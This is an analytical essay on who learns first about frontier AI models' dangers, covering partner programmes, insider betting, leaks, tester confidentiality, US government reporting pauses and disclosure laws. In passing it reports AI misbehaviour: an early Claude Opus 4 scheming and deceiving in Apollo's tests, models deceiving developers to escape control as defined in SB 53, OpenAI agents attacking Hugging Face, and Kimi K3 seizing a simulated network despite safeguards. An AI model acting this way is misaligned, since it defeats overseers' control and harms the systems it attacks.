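Early knowledge can enrich the people who have it without making anyone safer. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes what information is worth to one person from what it is worth to society. It also separates foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will learn in time, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery uncovers facts that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy. Knowing an AI model's release date early is foreknowledge.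 Finding a software flaw is closer to discovery, since a flaw can go unnoticed for 27 years.

An example using Hirshleifer's figures shows how foreknowledge can be profitable but useless. In a village of 1,000 people, each person has 100 units of corn today and will have 200 next year if the weather is good, or 80 if it is bad. They can trade two kinds of contract. One costs 0.3 units of corn today and pays one unit next year only if the weather is good. The other costs 0.5 units and pays one unit only if the weather is bad. The bad-year contract costs more, even though bad weather is less likely, because corn would then be scarce.

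Each villager can also plant one unit of corn today. One kind of seed yields 2.5 units in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and the other does the reverse. At current prices the bad-year crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units and the good-year crop only 0.75, so everybody plants the bad-year seed.

Now one villager secretly learns that the weather will be good. The villager sells claims to 82.5 units of bad-year corn, which will never exist, for 41.25 units today, and uses those to buy 137.5 good-year contracts. The villager still plants the useless bad-year seed, because claims to its crop sell for more as long as nobody else knows.

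| Who knows that the year will be good | Informed villager's corn next year | Average for the other 999 | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 200 | 200,000 |
| One villager | 337.5 | About 199.9 | 200,000 |
| Everybody | 202.5 | 202.5 | 202,500 |

A villager who keeps the secret gains 137.5 units, all of it from neighbours, so the village as a whole gains nothing. If everyone knows, everyone plants the right seed and the village gains 2,500 units, but each villager gets only 2.5. A villager would therefore give up far more to be the only one who knows than to have everyone know. Hirshleifer concluded that people can spend too much on getting information first.

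He also noticed that once speculators have bought, they want the news to spread because it raises the value of what they hold. Under a confidentiality agreement, however, a partner who breaks the rules by trading on knowledge of an unreleased model still has to keep quiet until the developer announces it.

Unlike the informed villager, who has no reason to plant differently, a software company that learns of a flaw through Glasswing has good reason to fix it even if nobody else knows, because an attack would hurt its customers and its reputation. A confidential warning can therefore create real protection. Hirshleifer's argument applies to whatever else the company gains from knowing first. One way to separate the two kinds of benefit is to ask which would remain if everyone had the same information. A patch for Windows would be just as useful, but a winning bet on a release date would pay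 almost nothing.

### Partners that are also competitors

For cloud companies, the security and commercial benefits of early notice are hard to separate. Early notice of Meltdown and Spectre let the largest ones protect their customers, but it also let them offer protection for months while smaller rivals were still working on theirs. The number of customers who switched as a result is unknown.

Glasswing created similar overlaps. Google received Mythos Preview as a launch partner while developing competing models, and both Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to firms that were not on the list. There is no documented case of a partner using Mythos to take business from a rival. Amazon even stood to lose from the suspension that followed its warning in June, because it is a large investor in Anthropic. Nobody has named the other companies that called officials that week, so outsiders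 cannot tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic.

OpenAI, which was outside Glasswing, got the clearest competitive opening. LaCasse described its offer to Brussels as part of a pattern in which competitors presented themselves as alternatives while the EU waited for Anthropic. The offer also gave European defenders a capable model months before they had Mythos 5, so OpenAI may have made them safer while pursuing its own interests.

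### Who approves the partner list

At first Anthropic chose its own partners. By July the White House was deciding who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One source said approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

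Earlier events fit CNBC's account better than the official's. In June, the administration fell out with Anthropic over additions to the approved list for Mythos and reportedly approved the first companies to receive GPT-5.6.

Officials have legitimate reasons to want a say in who is on the list. They may know that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated an applicant, and they can request places for rural hospitals that a developer has no commercial reason to choose. But a place on the list is valuable, and the administration has published no rules for awarding one. No documented case shows officials using the list to reward a friend or punish a critic, though without such rules a rejected company would struggle to prove it if they had.

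Government control also achieves less once similar models are available elsewhere. In the same week, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. The White House has no say in who receives it.

### Bets on release dates

People have also tried to profit from AI companies' secrets on prediction markets, websites where users bet on future events. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information in connection with such bets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not said what the employee bet on or how much the bets made.

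Other evidence comes from betting patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described four accounts that together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

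These patterns justify suspicion but are not proof. An analyst looking back after a launch will notice new accounts that bet on the right date, but may overlook those that bet on the wrong one. A fairer test would count both the winning and losing accounts.

In the documented case involving the largest sum, US prosecutors have charged a Google software engineer with using confidential data to make about $1.2 million on the site Polymarket, after risking about $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The charges are allegations. The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches (Fortune, 2026), not on a model release. The case suggests how much a technology company's secrets can be worth, but it offers little evidence of how often people trade on information about unreleased AI.

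The people identified in these cases worked for the companies whose secrets they allegedly used. None of the cases involves a government tester, a hired red-teamer or a trusted partner, and none involves shares. Outside testers may be absent because they behave well, or because none who misused information has been caught.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recounts how prediction markets have openly courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a "signal". Hirshleifer's model gives this argument some support, since informed trading moves prices and so passes some information to others. But bets from the 13 new accounts could at most have revealed that a browser was coming. A hospital needs to know what a model can do to its servers, which the odds on a release date do not show.

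### When an early-notice programme leaks

Insiders can also pass their knowledge to attackers. Under the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws, usually two weeks before it publishes the patches, so that they can update their products. These companies sign nondisclosure agreements. According to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, hackers based in China exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in July 2025 and took over more than 400 servers. The victims included the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

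The timing of the attacks made people suspect a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May. MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). The attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its patches. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro made the case for a leak from the programme. The first patches were incomplete, and attackers soon got round them. Microsoft did not finish the repair until 21 July.

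Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had tipped off the hackers. None of these accounts names a member that leaked. The attackers could have found the flaws independently, as several teams did with Meltdown and Spectre, or learned of them from someone who had known since May. They cannot have developed the first attacks by studying the patch, because it did not yet exist.

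If a member did leak, the early notice most harmed people who never received it. According to Microsoft (2025), the flaws affected only organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, not customers of the cloud version. Those organisations faced two weeks of attacks before they had a complete fix.

### Whether a wider circle leaks more

Defenders of selective warning can cite the SharePoint case to explain why they leave people out. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with Glasswing's 11 launch partners, 39% with the roughly 50 organisations that had the model in April, and 87% with the 200 or so that had it after June. The 1% is invented, but at any fixed risk per recipient, the chance of a leak rises as more are told. Warning the 200th recipient also adds less protection than warning the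 first if the list starts with the companies whose software matters most.

However, the assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak is doubtful. CERT/CC has had very few leaks, none of them by the US government's cyber response teams, so CISA's wait is hard to justify as a precaution. A short list also doesn't guarantee secrecy, as the March leak about Mythos Preview showed.

The concern about leaks was more reasonable in ENISA's case, because new access arrangements can create new weaknesses. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to a hacking model, its spokesman gave no specifics. Spending some weeks on security was sensible, but the wait of more than three months after Anthropic's offer was probably longer than security alone required, since ENISA received OpenAI's models sooner.

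Microsoft responded to the SharePoint attacks by sharing less detail with some members instead of expelling them. According to Paganini, companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China, now get a written description but no working attack code. Windows Central reported that the restriction had quietly taken effect in July. A description is less useful than attack code for building defences, but also less useful to an attacker who obtains it.

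Developers can limit what each recipient knows in other ways. A volunteer who maintains one program only needs to hear about its flaws. A leak would then put that program's users at risk, but would not expose any of the thousands of flaws Anthropic has found elsewhere.

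## What early observers may say, to whom and when

Most early observers need permission to share what they have learned. The wait for permission is the clearance time in the formula for usable margin. The tester in the first invented example waited ten days. Real testers usually wait until the developer announces the model, and some kinds of secrecy have no end date.

### Hired testers and independent evaluators

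A contract usually limits what a hired red-teamer may say. When OpenAI recruited for its red-teaming network in 2023, it told applicants that membership would not stop them from publishing their own research, but that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. A red-teamer on such a project can report a danger to OpenAI, but has nobody else to tell if the company thinks the danger is minor.

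Independent evaluators can often get better terms, because a company gains little from an outside opinion that it visibly controls. METR had normally kept the final say over its reports, but its August 2025 report on GPT-5 was an exception. METR tested the model under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website.

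Accepting company review in exchange for greater access may have been a good bargain. An evaluator who sees more of a model can find more, and the company might use its review only to remove a trade secret or a working attack. But readers of an approved report cannot tell what the company removed, or whether the evaluator softened a sentence in advance to get approval.

The clearest written protection for publishing is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories promise independent evaluators access to their riskiest models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing customers' data. A company can delay publication for 30 business days after it learns of a finding, or longer in exceptional cases where publishing would make the danger materially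 worse.

This promise covers models already on the market. Extending it to unreleased ones would help less than it seems. In the first invented example, the tester finishes the analysis on day 14. Thirty business days is about 42 calendar days, so the warning could come out as late as day 56, and a server owner who needs 60 days for repairs would finish on day 116. An owner who waited for the release on day 30, then took 14 days to understand the problem and 60 to fix it, would finish on day 104.

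Trusted partners can say more to one another than red-teamers can. Anthropic asked its Glasswing partners to share what they learned, and a partner that finds a flaw in someone else's software can report it to the maintainers. But no partner is known to have told the public about Mythos Preview, which the partners used for several weeks before April.

### Government testers

American officials work under agreements with the developers. The 2026 agreements cover tests before release as well as research and assessments after it, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. In May, the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the section of its website describing them without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This makes it hard for outsiders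 to know whether CAISI could publish a result that a company disliked.

Even without an agreement, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

Executive Order 14409 adds confidentiality terms that protect the company and classification that protects the state. The text in the Federal Register subjects the government's early access to "nondisclosure requirements". It also classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking skills and tells agencies to share the resulting assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That passage does not mention hospitals, software maintainers or the public.

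The order is unclear about who decides what is appropriate. Right after the words about sharing, it gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, took this to mean that the director decides when to share. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, took it to mean in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The lawyers' reading fits the wording better, since the order's previous sentence tells agencies to "determine the threshold". If they are right, sharing is a joint task for the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and any of the three could presumably delay it.

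Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider which employees will need security clearances. Clearances let a company learn the government's results, but they also restrict who inside the company can discuss them. A cleared manager might learn that the NSA had found something alarming but be unable to explain it to an uncleared engineer who could fix it.

Classification applies to the government's findings, but a developer that discovers the same ability in its own tests can generally publish what it found, as Anthropic did in April. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so the owner of a vulnerable server could not use it to demand a warning.

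The American order does not cover UK AISI, though official-secrets law can apply to its staff. The institute is probably restrained more by its reliance on developers, who share models voluntarily and might withhold the next one if it published before they were ready.

### The pause in American reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary, this was a pause while the government implemented the new executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

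CAISI kept publishing assessments. On 8 July it completed one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and then published it (CAISI (2026)). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the files needed to run the model independently, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

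The two institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting a browser component, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

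This public warning was useful but preliminary. A small business could learn from it that within days anyone might be able to download a model that sometimes takes over a weakly defended network once it has a way in. But because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

Publishing was easier because the model was already public, as with CAISI's DeepSeek reports. Results for American models were included mainly for comparison with the Chinese one.

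On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked CAISI from publishing reports and removed documents about the testing agreements. He also cited accounts that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna (2026)). If those accounts are accurate, the restrictions affected the content of CAISI's published reports as well as which reports it could publish.

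By November CAISI had become CAISSI. It still had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article's claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. A NIST page from early December lists another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, as open for comment until 22 February 2027.

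The centre still publishes guidance and assessments of Chinese models, but it has not published an assessment of a new American model during the pause. Nobody has announced when the pause will end. The work of carrying out the order no longer explains the pause well, because the White House finished the testing framework in August.

The pause took away less advance warning than its critics might suppose, because the earlier reports had not given the public a head start. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published the results 28 and 13 days after it. The main loss is that outsiders have fewer such reports to check a developer's account of its model against.

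### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). No report of its release has followed.

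Early observers most need the framework's missing text to know what happens after a bad result. The order lets the government help select trusted partners, so the government has some way to spread a confidential warning. Only people who have read the framework know whether it sets a date for telling anyone else, or lets a tester appeal if officials decide to tell nobody.

### What developers must report by law

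Some laws require developers to report dangers regardless of their contracts. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the code of practice gives its signatories a detailed way to meet them. The strictest rules apply to the largest developers or the most capable models.

| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
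|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Incident that puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
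| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the day of deployment |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed the computing threshold for systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
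| EU code | Full report on the model's risks | AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market |
| EU code | Summary of that report | The public, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | None |

Authorities get most of these reports, and sooner than the public does. The public mainly gets documents tied to a release, and developers can remove trade secrets and security details from them. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. The summary could help legislators see a trend, but a hospital would get it far too late to act on it.

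A test result alone does not trigger any of the incident deadlines. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The developer has no incident to report if, for example, a tester finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server.

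SB 53 may also miss some real attacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but nobody is known to have been injured. Under the law's wording, the attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including that attack (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). A lawsuit can make such incidents public, but this one came four months after the attack.

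Two of the duties can inform an authority before a model is released. California's summaries of internal risks cover models that the public may never have heard of, so a state office could learn of a danger months early. But the developer writes the summary and can choose a slower schedule. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of knowing that it will. The notification can come during training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential in both the notification and the later risk report.

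President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The article gives no deadline, recipient or penalty. In September Trump had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor that, ABC News reported. The October demand may therefore be closer to a strong request than a law. It also would not cover a dangerous ability that testers found before an incident occurred.

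### Whistleblowers

An observer who thinks a developer is hiding a danger may have to break a promise in order to report it. Whistleblower laws protect some people who do this, mostly employees who go to the authorities.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company may not punish them or enforce a contract that forbids such a report. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators dropped them. Anyone, including an outside tester, can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the act does not free that tester from a non-disclosure agreement.

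Other laws fill part of the gap. A 2016 federal law gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from trade-secret claims if they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official or a lawyer. New York's general whistleblower law protects some freelancers as well as employees, and covers dangers to public health or safety. Neither law helps evaluation organisations such as METR much, because their main fear is losing access to the next model, which a developer can withhold without dismissing anyone.

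The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. It covers self-employed people and contractors' staff, and treats cancelling a contract early as a possible form of retaliation. Since August it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent or obvious. But the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody is breaking EU law, and building a model that is good at hacking does not in itself break the law.

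Government testers have separate protection. American civil servants may publicly disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a law forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. They must take classified findings to an inspector general or another authorised recipient, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA have their own rules. British law protects workers who report a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, unless the disclosure is itself a crime.

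These laws have not removed the fear of speaking. ABC News reported that the two former officials who described CAISSI's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. A reporting line is much less sensitive than a classified test result.

### Whether an early finding has ever reached the public first

Early testers have published findings before a model's general release, but in the documented cases they did so after the developer announced the model or on the same day. UK AISI published its first tests of Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced the model in April, while most people still could not use it. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day OpenAI announced that model. AISI wrote that the jumps in hacking ability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April prompted international warnings.

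No outside tester is documented as having warned the public about a particular model before its developer did. The closest case is the advice that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published on 30 March, but nobody has shown that a test of Mythos Preview prompted it. The March press leak came before the developer's warning, but it was not a deliberate warning. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, since the two institutes published their findings before the planned release of the weights but after people could already use the model.

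Testers may have had little reason to speak publicly before the developer did. In most early tests the developer can still change the model, so a private report may remove the danger. In 2025 Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates, and it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The public read about Apollo's advice in the system card on release day, when a warning about the early version would no longer have helped anyone.

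A finding about a model's hacking ability is harder to resolve in private, because the owners of vulnerable software still need to fix it even if the developer holds the model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The table below lists the ordinary disclosure routes, excluding whistleblowing. Entries that include "so far" describe what observers have done, because the full terms of most agreements are not public.

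| Observer | Permitted recipients | Earliest date for the public | Who can lift the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired red-teamer | The developer | Any date the contract sets; possibly never | The developer |
| Independent evaluator, before release | The developer | So far, the day of the announcement | The developer, or the evaluator if its contract allows |
| Independent evaluator, after release, under the EU code | The developer, then anyone | Normally no later than 30 business days after the developer learns of the finding | The evaluator |
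| Trusted partner | The developer, other partners and maintainers of flawed software | So far, the day of the announcement | The developer |
| CAISSI | The developer and other US agencies | None set for American models | The administration, within the limits of trade-secret law |
| US agencies using the classified benchmark | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None set | Officials with the power to declassify |
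| UK AISI | The developer and the British government | So far, after the announcement | The British government, in practice probably with the developer's agreement |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The governor, the legislature, and federal and state agencies | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 | The office, for those recipients |
| EU AI Office | National authorities, where appropriate | None set | The Commission, within its duty to protect trade secrets |
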